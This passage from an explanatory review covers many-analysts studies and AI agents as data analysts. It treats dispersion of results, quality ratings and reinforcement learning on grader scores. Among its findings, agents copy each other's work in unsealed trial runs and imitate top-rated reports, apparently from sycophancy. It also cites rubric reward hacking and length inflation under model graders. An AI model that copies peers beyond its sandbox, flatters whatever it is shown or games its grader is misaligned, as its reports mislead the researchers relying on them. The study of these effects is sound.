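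To cover 100 claims, Aczel and colleagues used only about five analysts for most of them, because they thought 500 reanalyses was the most they could organise. They warn that five may not capture the full range of results for a claim. A method that one analyst in ten would choose has a 59% chance of not appearing among five analyses. Five analyses of a claim are also far too few to estimate how the spread of results changes with peer ratings, which was possible in the finance study with its 164 teams.

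### What showing the original paper costs

The reanalysts received the original article along with the data, so they could see the published method and result. Aczel and colleagues considered hiding the method, but many articles mix theory with analysis and never state their hypotheses clearly. Removing the method could therefore have deleted information the reanalysts needed to understand the claim. The organisers considered this a greater risk than showing the method, and they told the reanalysts to decide for themselves how to test the claim.

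This choice reduces one source of disagreement that affected the red card study, where teams interpreted the question differently. But it also makes the reanalyses less independent. A reanalyst who has seen the original covariates may adopt them without considering others, which would make the 74% an overestimate of what fresh analysts would find. Aczel and colleagues point out that the bias could also go the other way, because researchers like to report something new.

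Anchoring could also affect the ratings. If reanalysts who stayed close to the published method were rated medium, and those who built more elaborate models were rated high, the medium-rated analyses would match the original more often because they had copied more of it. The article gives no evidence that this happened, but it would produce the same pattern as the second of the two published readings.

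The organisers asked whether reanalysts already knew the original study. In the 41 cases where they knew it, 34 reanalyses (83%) reached the original conclusion, compared with 337 of the other 463 (73%). This is a weak test of anchoring, because the other reanalysts could also read the paper before starting. A better test would give some reanalysts only the claim, the data and a codebook, and compare their results with those of reanalysts who had the whole article.

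## AI agents as analysts and reviewers

Researchers can cheaply run far more AI analysts per question than the five or so human analysts Aczel and colleagues had for most claims. Two researchers spent $1,558 to repeat the design of the finance study with 150 AI agents as analysts and others as reviewers. The analysts disagreed, often because they had chosen different measures, and the reviews did not bring their results closer together. In other 2026 studies, AI analyses that had passed a quality check still reached conflicting conclusions.

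### 150 agents and one market

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same instructions and about seven billion records of trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents ran in Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which a language model writes and runs code on its own. Of these, 100 used the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Opus 4.6. Each agent wrote a report estimating how much six features of the market had changed per year. Only one of the six, market efficiency, also appeared in the human study.

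The researchers ran each agent in a sealed environment. *When AI Analysts Disagree*, a later paper by the same researchers that treats the experiment as a pilot, reports that agents had found and copied each other's work in trial runs without this precaution. Because the agents reported their estimates in different units, another AI agent read their code and converted the estimates to percentage changes per year.

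| Feature of the market | Median change per year | Interquartile range (points) | Most influential fork | Variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.1% | 2.4 | Absolute or signed measure | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.2% | 0.4 | Level or logarithm | 88% |
| Realised spread | +4.8% | 5.3 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Volume | +5.8% | 10.7 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility within the day | +3.1% | 0.5 | Level or logarithm | 21% |
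| Price impact | −10.3% | 10.3 | Type of measure | 62% |

The instructions defined the quoted spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices on offer. All 150 agents found that it had narrowed, and by similar amounts. Most of the small differences came from whether an agent fitted a trend to the spread or to its logarithm. The instructions were less specific about volume and price impact, which is how far trading moves the price, and the interquartile range of the agents' estimates was more than 10 percentage points for both. For four of the six features, the interquartile range was more than three times the standard error that a typical agent reported.

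The agents used fewer methods than people do. All 150 fitted a trend line by ordinary regression. None averaged percentage changes from one period to the next, whereas 58% of the human finance teams did. That method can produce absurd estimates like some of the human teams'. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the wording of the instructions may have steered the agents towards trend lines. But they also cite a study by Huang, Menkveld and Yu, who gave 158 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same task as the human teams and found that they also concentrated on a narrow set of methods.

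### How one choice reverses the trend in volume

The agents' task was to determine whether daily trading volume had changed over time. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew about 6.1% a year. The other 60 measured it in shares and found that it fell about 4.6% a year.

Both answers can be right, because dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price. If the number of shares traded falls by 4% in a year and the price rises by 10%, dollar volume rises by 5.6%. SPY's price rose steeply over the decade, so the two trends diverged. The agents chose different estimands, and the instructions did not say which to use.

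Agents that made the same choice agreed almost perfectly, with an interquartile range of 0.25 points among those that used dollars and 0.11 among those that counted shares. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so filtering by significance would have kept both answers. The overall median of +5.8% mostly reflects which group was larger. If 16 of the agents that used dollars had counted shares instead, the median would have been negative.

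For market efficiency, the smaller choice between signed and absolute autocorrelation had a similar effect. Many agents measured autocorrelation, which is how strongly one price change predicts the next. It should be near zero in an efficient market. If it moves from −0.10 to −0.05, the signed value increases but the absolute value decreases. Among the agents that used autocorrelation, the median trend was +1.6% for absolute values and −0.6% for signed ones.

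Part of that contrast may come from converting the yearly change to a percentage by dividing it by the measure's average. A signed autocorrelation can have a negative average, which would make a rise appear as a fall.

### What each model prefers

The two models made different choices. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over longer and shorter intervals. Opus agents usually fitted trends to logarithms, and Sonnet agents usually fitted them to the original values. 80% of the Opus agents measured volume in dollars, while the Sonnet agents split evenly.

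*When AI Analysts Disagree* concludes that much of the dispersion comes from differences between models. The figures in the earlier paper support this for the quoted spread, where the model an agent ran on explains 45% of the variance. The model explains only 13% for efficiency and less than 10% for volume, price impact and the realised spread (the part of the spread that market makers keep as gross profit). Even among agents running on Sonnet, about half gave one answer about volume and half gave the other.

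These preferences also complicate an argument Gao and Xiao make about human analysts. They reason that AI agents lack people's individual training and incentives, so any disagreement among agents must come from the research question. The largest disagreements do seem to require an ambiguous question, but the agents' answers to it also depended on which model they ran on, much as human answers may depend on training.

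To check whether the pattern was specific to Anthropic's models, the researchers gave the first task to 36 agents running OpenAI's Codex, and 35 finished. The median trend in the quoted spread matched that of the Claude agents to one decimal place (−6.2%), and the median trend in volatility was 2.9%, compared with 3.1% for the Claude agents. For volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares, and their interquartile range was 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. A researcher who used only Codex would probably have concluded that the answer was robust, although the one agent that used dollars found growth of 5.8%.

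### What the AI reviewers did

Two AI evaluators, one running on Sonnet and one on Opus, read each report. They scored the whole report and each of its six analyses from 0 to 10, and commented on the main weaknesses in the statistical strategy. The agents then received these scores and comments and revised their work.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* reproduces the evaluators' instructions but gives no figure for how closely their scores agreed. It also does not compare each evaluator's scores for reports from its own model with its scores for reports from the other model. As a rough comparison, models from two companies agreed on 66% of the analytical options they assessed in the multiverse system that the researchers built after the pilot.

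The evidence on whether the evaluators preferred certain measures is only indirect. Four of the five top-rated reports measured price impact trade by trade, as 56% of the agents had originally done. Five reports picked at random would include at least four of that kind about 27% of the time, so this result gives little reason to suspect a preference.

Gao and Xiao describe the relationship between rated quality and dispersion as mixed. It was statistically significant for volume and price impact, but not for efficiency, the quoted spread or volatility. In the two significant cases, the agents had split into groups that used different measures. Results vary less among reports that use the same measure, whatever their quality, so the relationship could arise if evaluators modestly preferred one measure.

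The table gives the interquartile range at each stage, in percentage points.

| Feature | First reports | After AI review | After seeing the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The reviews hardly changed the dispersion, even though the agents made many revisions. Of the 150 agents, 42% changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. But these changes had no common direction. Across all six features, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

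The interquartile range was a poor way to detect convergence on volume. It stays equal to the gap between the agents that counted shares and those that used dollars as long as each group contains more than a quarter of the agents. After the reviews, 20 of the 60 share-counting agents could have switched to dollars without changing the range. The directions in which individual estimates moved are better evidence, and they were balanced too, with 41% of volume estimates moving towards the median and 40% away.

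Gao and Xiao contrast this result with the human study, in which they say each round of feedback contributed about equally. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because written comments also did little to narrow the human teams' interquartile range. The comments mostly moved extreme estimates closer to the rest, and the agents had few extreme estimates.

The experiment also tested only one simple kind of review. The evaluators commented on each report separately, so one agent might be told to change its measure and another to change its standard errors. Nobody asked the evaluators to choose between dollar and share volume for all the agents. No group of agents revised without feedback, so some of the 42% might have changed a measure anyway. The researchers accept that a more elaborate review system might do better.

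### Copying the top-rated reports

In the last stage, every agent received the five reports with the highest average scores and submitted another revision. Many agents then adopted methods from those reports. For price impact, 58 of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio (the size of price changes relative to the amount traded) switched to the trade-by-trade measure that four of the top five reports used. All 84 agents already using that measure kept it.

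Gao and Xiao report that the interquartile range fell by 80% to 99% "within converging measure families". That range covers the quoted spread, price impact and certain groups of agents, such as those that counted shares, but excludes cases where agents moved apart. Across all agents, dispersion fell for three features, rose for two and stayed the same for volume. The simple average of the six percentage changes is a fall of about 1.5%. The 47% decline in the human study covered all teams' estimates, so the 1.5% figure is the fairer comparison.

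Estimates became more dispersed when agents copied part of a method and differed on the rest. When measuring efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios. Some tracked signed values, as in two of the top five reports, and found a trend of about +5.5%, while others tracked absolute values and found almost no trend.

For volatility, the share of agents that treated 2020 and 2022 as exceptional years rose from 1% at the start to 96% at the end. This copied adjustment cut estimated growth by more than half, from about 3% a year to roughly 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on whether an agent used logarithms. Nobody knows whether the new estimates are more accurate.

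The volume estimates are the best evidence that agents were not working out which measure was better. Two of the top five reports measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 agents kept their original measure.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* calls this a near-random reshuffle and attributes it to imitation, probably driven by sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whatever they are shown. Imitation alone does not quite explain the numbers. If each agent had copied one of the five reports at random, about 60 would have ended up with their original measure. The agents seem to have favoured whichever measure they were not already using, perhaps because the instructions asked for "another revised version". By the end,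 88 of the 150 counted shares, so the median must have changed from growth to decline, while the interquartile range stayed exactly the same.

The scores that determined the top five reports may not have applied to the analyses the agents copied. The evaluators' instructions refer to the first reports, but the agents saw revised versions. No agent had counted trades in its first report, so the top-five report that counted them must have changed its volume measure after review. Unless the researchers had the revised reports scored again, that report's high rating was partly for an analysis it no longer contained.

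### Analyses that passed a quality check

The pilot used one data set, and its reviewers could criticise an analysis but not exclude it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Zhiwei Steven Wu used three data sets and removed the analyses that failed an AI audit. They also told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, so that results would not differ simply because agents had estimated different quantities.

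The data sets were the red card records, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys with questions on television news. Four language models produced 4,946 analyses. The auditor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each agent's work, including its code and intermediate results. It scored features such as the handling of uncertainty and the choice of method from 0 to 10, then gave an overall verdict. In all, 3,303 analyses (67%) passed. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) gives a pass rate of 86% for the same study, possibly from a different version of the paper.

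Results still diverged among the analyses that passed. In the television news task, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. This difference came from choices such as the number of covariates, the type of regression and whether to combine survey years.

The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and told others to find the strongest possible evidence for it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. The audit rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to seek confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. Rejecting these analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it.

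In fewer than 1% of analyses, an agent misread the direction of its result, for instance by claiming support for the hypothesis when the estimate pointed the other way. The auditor did not reliably catch these errors, although a simple program could correct them by checking the sign. The auditor ran on Sonnet 4.5, and under neutral instructions it rejected 5% of the analyses by that model and 19% to 29% of those by the other three models. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have favoured methods it would have chosen itself. The study used only one auditor, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

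*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used human reviewers as well as AI ones. The researchers kept the data, question, model and review process the same and changed only the agents' personas (the character and outlook set by their instructions). Agents with different personas reached different conclusions even when neither the AI nor the human reviewers had found major methodological errors. Lenient AI reviewers therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement among approved analyses, unless the human reviewers missed the same errors.

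Cui and Alexander (2026) used a weaker check in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. They had six models from three companies write code for the same analysis of public appointments in New Brunswick, with 480 attempts in total. They checked whether the output files had the right columns, data types and ranges of values, and almost all did. The estimated slopes still varied in size and sign, even when the researchers set the randomness of the models' output to its minimum. Most of the slopes were not statistically significant, so many of the differences in sign may mean little. Because the check did not assess whether the methods were sound, it cannot show that good analyses diverge. *When AI Analysts Disagree* cites two more 2026 papers, one by Rabanser and colleagues and one by Allen and Peterson, as support for the same broad conclusion with other data and models.

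Cui and Alexander trace many of the differences to steps their instructions had left open, such as how to sort records and what to do with missing values. To fill in such gaps, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red card study, but let them depart from it for good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original result, and the choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion.

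## Why ratings and results come apart

Five of the studies compared quality ratings with results in ways that fit in one table. These studies differ in who gave the ratings, what the raters could see and which outcome the researchers tested.

| Study | Raters per analysis | Could raters see the results? | Inter-rater reliability | Outcome tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red card, first round | About 5 | No | None published | Size and spread of the final odds ratios | Median 1.31 for higher-rated teams and 1.28 for the rest, with similar spread |
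| Red card, second round | 2 or 3 | Yes | None published | Size of the odds ratio | Correlation of −.03 with raters' confidence |
| Ecology | 3 to 6 | No, but they had the data and code | 0.01 for scores, −0.14 for categories | Deviation from the average | Ratings explained about 1% or less |
| Finance | 2 | Yes | None published | Spread of the estimates | Interquartile range a third narrower per standard deviation of rating |
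| One hundred claims | At least 2 | Yes | None published | Match with the published conclusion | 84% for medium ratings, 73% for high |
| AI agents | 2 (AI) | Yes | None published | Spread of the estimates | Significant link for two market features but not for three others |

The speech study also found little to no link between ratings and effects. The immigration study is harder to include because each team reported many estimates, and it is unclear which one should represent the team. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* leaves it out of a similar comparison for that reason.

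Where researchers checked, better-rated analyses did not give systematically larger or smaller effects. In finance, the median estimate hardly changed with the rating. In ecology, Gould and colleagues found no difference in average effect between the four publishability categories. Findings differ across studies on whether better-rated analyses give more similar results.

### Why the finance study may differ

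The findings differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. The finance result concerns the spread of the middle half of the estimates, while the ecology study tested each estimate's distance from the average. When Menkveld and colleagues ran a test closer to the ecology one, they also found no significant link with peer ratings.

Sample size also matters. The finance teams supplied nearly a thousand estimates across six hypotheses, while the red card study had 29 odds ratios. But the ecology study had 210 effects and still found almost no link between ratings and results, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

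The finance evaluators were more senior than the analysts and scored each hypothesis separately, which may have made them better judges. They also knew the estimates, so they may have marked down papers with odd results. Because every evaluator was senior and knew the estimates, the study can't separate the two influences. Removing the estimates from half of the papers they scored would have helped.

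### Noisy ratings

One possible explanation is that the ratings contain too much noise to track anything. A reviewer's score depends partly on the analysis and partly on that reviewer's habits, attention and mood. Averaging several reviewers cancels some of the individual part. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters when a single rater has reliability *r*:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

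In a hypothetical example, if a single rater has a reliability of 0.2, the average of four raters has a reliability of 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or 0.5.

Noise also weakens the correlation between ratings and results, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The true correlation is the one that perfectly reliable ratings would have with the results. If it is 0.5 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, researchers should expect to observe about 0.35. (This assumes that they measure the results without error.)

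With 29 teams, as in the red card study, a correlation of 0.35 is easy to miss because it falls inside the 95% interval around a correlation of zero, which is about ±0.37. The table shows how the chance of detecting a correlation of this size at the 5% significance level depends on the number of raters.

| Raters per analysis | Reliability of the average | Expected correlation | Chance of detecting it with 29 teams |
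|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 63% |
| Perfectly reliable ratings | 1.00 | 0.50 | 80% |

A study with four raters per analysis would need about 60 teams to have an 80% chance of finding this link.

The ecology study is the only one in the first table with a published reliability, and its results fit the noise explanation well. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.01, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to an observed correlation of 0.05, which explains 0.25% of the variance. The 0–100 scores explained 0.3% for the blue tits and 0.7% for the eucalyptus. Noise alone could therefore have hidden a substantial relationship. The match is rough because the ecology model also adjusted for how harsh each reviewer was, which may have made the scores somewhat more reliable.

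Adding more reviewers would not have been a practical remedy. If one reviewer's rating has a reliability of 0.01, each analysis needs 99 reviewers for the average rating to reach 0.5. If the real reliability is zero, no number of reviewers would help, because their scores have nothing in common that averaging could reveal.

The studies don't show a clearer link between ratings and results when more people rate each analysis, even though noise should matter less then. The first red card round had about twice as many raters per analysis as the second, but its link was no clearer. The finance study had only two evaluators per paper and showed the strongest link. Its evaluators may have agreed more than the ecology reviewers did, either because of their experience or because they reacted to the same strange estimates.

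### Why more raters do not make ratings valid

Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure, in this case the quality of an analysis. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, because raters can agree closely and all be wrong.

Suppose quality contributes 1 unit to the variance of individual scores, tastes shared by all the raters contribute 3, and individual quirks contribute 16. Raters have the first two sources in common, so a single rater's reliability is (1 + 3) ÷ 20, or 0.2, as in the earlier example. Averaging four raters' scores reduces the contribution of the quirks from 16 to 4 and raises reliability to 0.5. With 100 raters, reliability reaches 0.96.

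The correlation between the average score and quality also rises, from 0.22 with one rater to 0.35 with four and 0.49 with 100. But it can't exceed 0.5, because averaging does not remove the tastes that raters share. If everyone in a field has learned to distrust comparisons without covariates, a hundred reviewers will mark down such a comparison even when it answers the question. Copies of one AI model might share even more of their preferences than human reviewers do.

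A null result can't show that ratings are worthless, partly because noise and small samples can hide a real link. Deviation from the average estimate may also be the wrong measure of what the raters noticed. In the ecology study, for example, the rating scale penalised analyses that overstated their precision. An analysis whose standard error is far too small has a serious flaw and deserves a low score, but its estimate may still be close to the average, so the score would not predict deviation.

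Even when ratings predict which analyses agree with each other, this may be because raters prefer a popular method, whether or not it is the best one.

### Too little difference in quality

Ratings also can't predict results well if nearly all the analyses are about equally good. Most of the analysts were researchers, and many knew that peers would examine their work. Suppose the correlation between quality and results is 0.5 across all the analyses people might attempt. If the study attracts only competent analysts and this halves the spread in quality, the correlation falls to about 0.28.

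A narrow range of quality would also make the ratings look unreliable. Suppose each reviewer's score typically misses an analysis's true quality by 15 points. The reliability of a single score is 0.5 if true quality has a standard deviation of 15 points, but only 0.1 if the standard deviation is 5 points, even though the reviewers are equally accurate. Low agreement in the ecology study could therefore mean that the reviewers were poor judges, that the analyses were similar in quality, or both.

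This explanation fits the study of one hundred claims best, because its published comparison covers only analyses rated acceptable. It fits the other studies less well. Speech analyses received average overall ratings from 20 to 91.5, and only 13 of the 79 eucalyptus effects came from teams that received no rating of "major revision" or worse. Noise also spreads scores, so quality may have varied less than the ratings did. But Gould and colleagues saw flaws that their reviewers had missed, so not all the ecology analyses were sound.

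The results also have to vary, and the effects in the immigration study were tiny and varied little. Gould and colleagues point to two large psychology projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. Results differed less between laboratories when the average effect was small, which may help explain why most of the eucalyptus effects were close together.

A direct test would mix deliberately flawed analyses with sound ones and check whether reviewers can tell them apart. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu came close to this when they told some AI agents to seek confirmation. The auditor rejected those agents' analyses far more often than the others, so a grader can detect some differences in quality when they are large.

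### Equally defensible choices

Raters could also be judging quality well. If two methods are equally defensible, a good reviewer should give them similar scores even when they lead to different results. The results of highly rated analyses would then vary about as much as those of the rest, and raters would agree that the highly rated analyses were sound.

The study of one hundred claims has the best evidence that analyses peers consider acceptable can still reach different results. Evaluators agreed that 99 analyses were acceptable, yet about a quarter of those did not reach the published conclusion. In the first round of the red card study, the higher-rated teams' results varied as much as the rest. The finance study supports the pattern only partly, because its higher-rated papers agreed more closely with each other.

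A multiverse analysis can show the effect of analytic choices without differences in analysts' skill, because one team runs every version. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* re-examined Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's multiverse analysis of digital technology use and well-being among British adolescents. It pooled 1,667 versions, all with control variables. The average standardised association was −0.01, and the standard deviation between versions was 0.017. Defensible choices could therefore change the sign of the association, but the differences were small. Some versions used different measures of well-being, so they did not all estimate exactly the same thing.

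It is hard to say who should decide which analytic choices are defensible. The red card analysts could not agree on whether adjusting for a player's club was reasonable or a major mistake. When raters disagree this much, an average score in the middle of the scale may combine two opposite judgements. The ecology reviewers' lack of agreement is therefore weak support for the idea that they recognised many equally good methods, since their scores should have been more alike if they had.

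### Different estimands

Two well-executed analyses can also reach different results because they estimate different quantities. In the AI market experiment, trading volume grew when agents measured it in dollars and fell when they counted shares. A reviewer could reasonably give both analyses the highest rating. Auspurg and Brüderl made a similar argument about the red card study, whose teams had interpreted the research question in several ways.

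If different estimands cause much of the dispersion, a more precise question should reduce it. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) tested this by having 146 research teams do the same task three times under increasingly strict instructions. The teams used American census survey data to estimate how eligibility for DACA affected full-time employment among people born in Mexico. DACA, which began in 2012, gave temporary work permission to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived in the United States as children.

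In Task 1, the teams could choose their own research design. In Task 2, the organisers specified who was in the treated group and who was in the comparison group, and teams had to compare how employment changed in the two groups after 2012. Task 3 kept this design, but the organisers supplied data they had already cleaned and sorted into the two groups. The following results leave out one team that misunderstood the task. Effects are in percentage points.

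| Result | Task 1: free design | Task 2: shared design | Task 3: prepared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Interquartile range | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Interquartile range, weighted by precision | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Interquartile range of sample size | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |
| Statistically significant effects | 78% | 60% | 64% |

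The shared design made sample sizes far more similar, but the estimates became slightly more spread out. This is weaker evidence against the estimand explanation than it seems, because Task 1 had already specified the population, the outcome and the years, so the teams had less room to answer different questions than the red card analysts did. Task 2 also changed the question somewhat by restricting the ages of the treated group and adding a requirement about education or military service that the organisers had mistakenly left out of Task 1.

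Many teams also did not follow the new definition exactly. For six of the eight criteria the organisers checked, 74% to 81% of teams used the most common definition of the treated group, which was also the correct one. If teams had made these choices independently, about 24% would have got all six right. The paper's text gives the share of exact matches as 20% to 25%, but its breakdown by field adds up to 47 of 145 teams, or 32%. Even small departures counted as mismatches, such as including people who arrived at age 16 when the rule required them to be younger.

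The Task 2 estimates formed two clusters. The larger was close to the typical Task 1 result, and the smaller was closer to the Task 3 results. Teams that followed the definition exactly were more likely to be in the smaller cluster. Precise instructions may therefore reduce dispersion only if teams follow them in the same way.

These clusters also show how deviation can mislead as a measure of quality. A team that followed every instruction in Task 2 and found an effect of 5 points, the later median, would have been 1.8 points from the Task 2 median, while a team that missed a criterion and found 3.2 points would have matched it exactly. The organisers' data set does not prove the true effect of DACA, but it shows that an average can reflect a common departure from the instructions.

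The study of marital status and heart disease gives the estimand explanation stronger support. The 16 teams' original estimates ranged from 0.72 to 1.31. Kowall and colleagues then ran a single type of longitudinal analysis with each team's choice of covariates. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis* reports that the relative risks then ranged only from 1.10 to 1.16. In this case, the covariates mattered much less than the type of comparison. But the rerun also removed differences in how the teams prepared the data, so it does not fully isolate the effect of the estimand.

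### Errors in data preparation

Raters usually read about an analysis after the team has selected the cases, defined the variables and dealt with missing values. If the decisive errors happen during those steps, ratings of the statistical method won't reflect them. In that case, giving every team the same prepared data should make their results vary less.

In Task 3, the interquartile range fell from 4.3 points to 2.7, a drop of 37%. This is the best evidence for the explanation, but it is not conclusive. The standard deviation did not fall, because some extreme estimates remained, including one of −81 percentage points. The variance of the effects did not fall significantly in any of the planned tests. The teams were also doing the task for the third time, and practice might have made their work more similar. A group that repeated Task 2 with unprepared data would have shown how much practice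 mattered.

Task 3 also removed different but reasonable decisions about preparing the data, not only errors, because the organisers' version replaced them all with one set. For example, DACA required people to have lived in the United States since June 2007, but the survey gives only the year of arrival. Some teams included people who had arrived in 2007 and others did not. The median effects in Task 1 were almost identical either way, at 2.9 and 3.0 points.

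Other differences were clearly mistakes. The survey records non-veterans as 1 and veterans as 2. The organisers read the teams' Task 2 code and found that four teams had apparently confused the two values, including non-veterans in the treated group where the instructions called for veterans. A reviewer who reads "high school graduates or veterans" in a team's write-up can't detect this error without seeing the code.

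Huntington-Klein and Portner also tested peer review. After each task, they randomly assigned two-thirds of the researchers to review another participant's work in pairs. Reviewers received a short write-up, usually with a table of results, and the other researcher's answers to a survey about the analysis. Review had no consistent effect on the estimates and did not significantly change their variance. This was a weak test of whether the reviewers could recognise problems, since researchers did not have to follow the advice and most submitted no revision.

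Reviewers could have caught some of the mistakes without reading any code, by comparing the researchers' descriptions of their samples with the Task 2 instructions line by line. An earlier version of the paper used those descriptions and found similar rates of departure from the instructions, so many teams had described a sample that did not match the definition. But people who review research often concentrate on the statistical model.

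In this study, teams' modeling choices explained little of the variation in effect size. The choice of estimator, survey weights and type of standard error together explained 16% of the variance in effects in Task 1, 7% in Task 2 and 2% in Task 3. With about ten such variables and 145 teams, chance alone would explain about 7%. The same choices explained more of the variation in whether results were statistically significant, at 23% in Task 2 and 34% in Task 3. A reviewer who judged these choices correctly could therefore have learned a good deal about whether a team would report a significant result, but little about the size of its estimate.

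Data preparation can't explain all the disagreement, because an interquartile range of 2.7 points remained when every team had the same data and design, and about a third of the teams found no significant effect. Access to the code would not necessarily expose hidden errors, since the ecology reviewers had it and still missed some flaws.

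## What a reward built on quality ratings would teach a model

No many-analysts study has trained a model on its ratings, so any account of the effects is an inference from how reinforcement learning uses scores and from experiments on other graded tasks. The main danger is that training turns a grader's slight preference for one of two defensible analyses into a consistent choice by the model, which would then report one conclusion where competent analysts would split between two.

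### From scores to habits

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers with each other. For data analysis, one round would have four steps:

1. The model receives a data set and a question, and writes several complete analyses.
2. A grader scores each one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
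4. The program adjusts the model so that analyses with positive values become more likely and those with negative values less likely.

Over thousands of rounds, the model picks up whatever the high-scoring analyses have in common.

Dividing by the standard deviation in step 3 can magnify small preferences. Suppose a model writes eight analyses of trading volume. Four measure it in dollars and score 0.80, and four count shares and score 0.70. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the values are +1 and −1. If the scores had been 0.76 and 0.74, the values would still be +1 and −1. Normally the analyses would also differ in other ways, and that extra variation would reduce the effect of a small gap.

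### What goes into a score

A grader's score can be split into four parts:

score = recognised soundness + taste + presentation + noise

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar sum of true quality, bias and noise. Here the bias has two parts, because a grader can favour either a method or the way a report describes it.

Recognised soundness covers the strengths and errors that the grader notices. This is the part a developer wants the model to learn from. An error that the grader misses, such as the miscoded veterans in the DACA study, does not lower the reward, so training does not discourage it.

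Taste is a preference among defensible choices, such as a liking for logarithms or long lists of covariates. Training a model on ratings that reflect taste makes the preferred choice more common even though it is no better than the alternative.

Presentation includes length, fluency and confident wording. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to write research plans, which became much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is more likely to mention something the grader checks for, and model graders tend to favour long answers anyway. The researchers therefore penalised plans of more than 750 words.

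Noise has no consistent direction, so it makes learning slower but largely cancels out over many rounds.

### Two defensible choices and a gap of 0.1

In the AI market experiment, trading volume grew in dollars but fell in shares, and agents running on Sonnet split evenly between the two measures. Suppose a developer trains such a model with a grader that gives the dollar version of the analysis 0.8 and the share version 0.7.

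Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. A small β means a weak penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so this quantity must be the same for every answer:

reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability)

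Rearranging it gives the result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

If the two measures start equally likely, their starting probabilities cancel, and with a β of 0.02 the odds in favour of dollars are exp(0.1 ÷ 0.02), or about 148 to 1.

| β | Odds in favour of dollars | Share of analyses reporting growth |
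|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

At a β of 0.02, switching from counting shares to counting dollars raises the average score by 0.049 and incurs a penalty of only 0.013. Even if the model had originally counted shares 80% of the time, the final odds would still be about 37 to 1 in favor of dollars.

A researcher who ran the trained model 100 times would see almost no dispersion and might conclude that the growth in volume was robust, even though the case for counting shares would be as good as before. *When AI Analysts Disagree* considers whether AI analysts might all settle on one "best" specification because developers train them to pick the best response. Its pilot found plenty of disagreement, so existing training had not settled this fork, but a reward for analysis quality could.

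The formula describes the end point of an idealised run on raw scores. Real runs stop earlier, and GRPO rescales the scores. But weakening or removing the penalty makes the problem worse. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026). Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that, under idealised conditions, the logarithm of the odds between two answers grows at a rate proportional to the gap in their rewards. If the odds start even and reach 3 to 1 after 100 updates, they reach 9 to 1 after 200 and 27 to 1 after 300.

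A model may stop giving one of two answers even if the grader scores them equally. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO mathematically without the penalty and found that when several answers are equally good, the model eventually gives only the one that was most likely at the start. A model that began by using dollars 55% of the time would end up always using them. With the penalty, equal scores would leave the split at 55 to 45.

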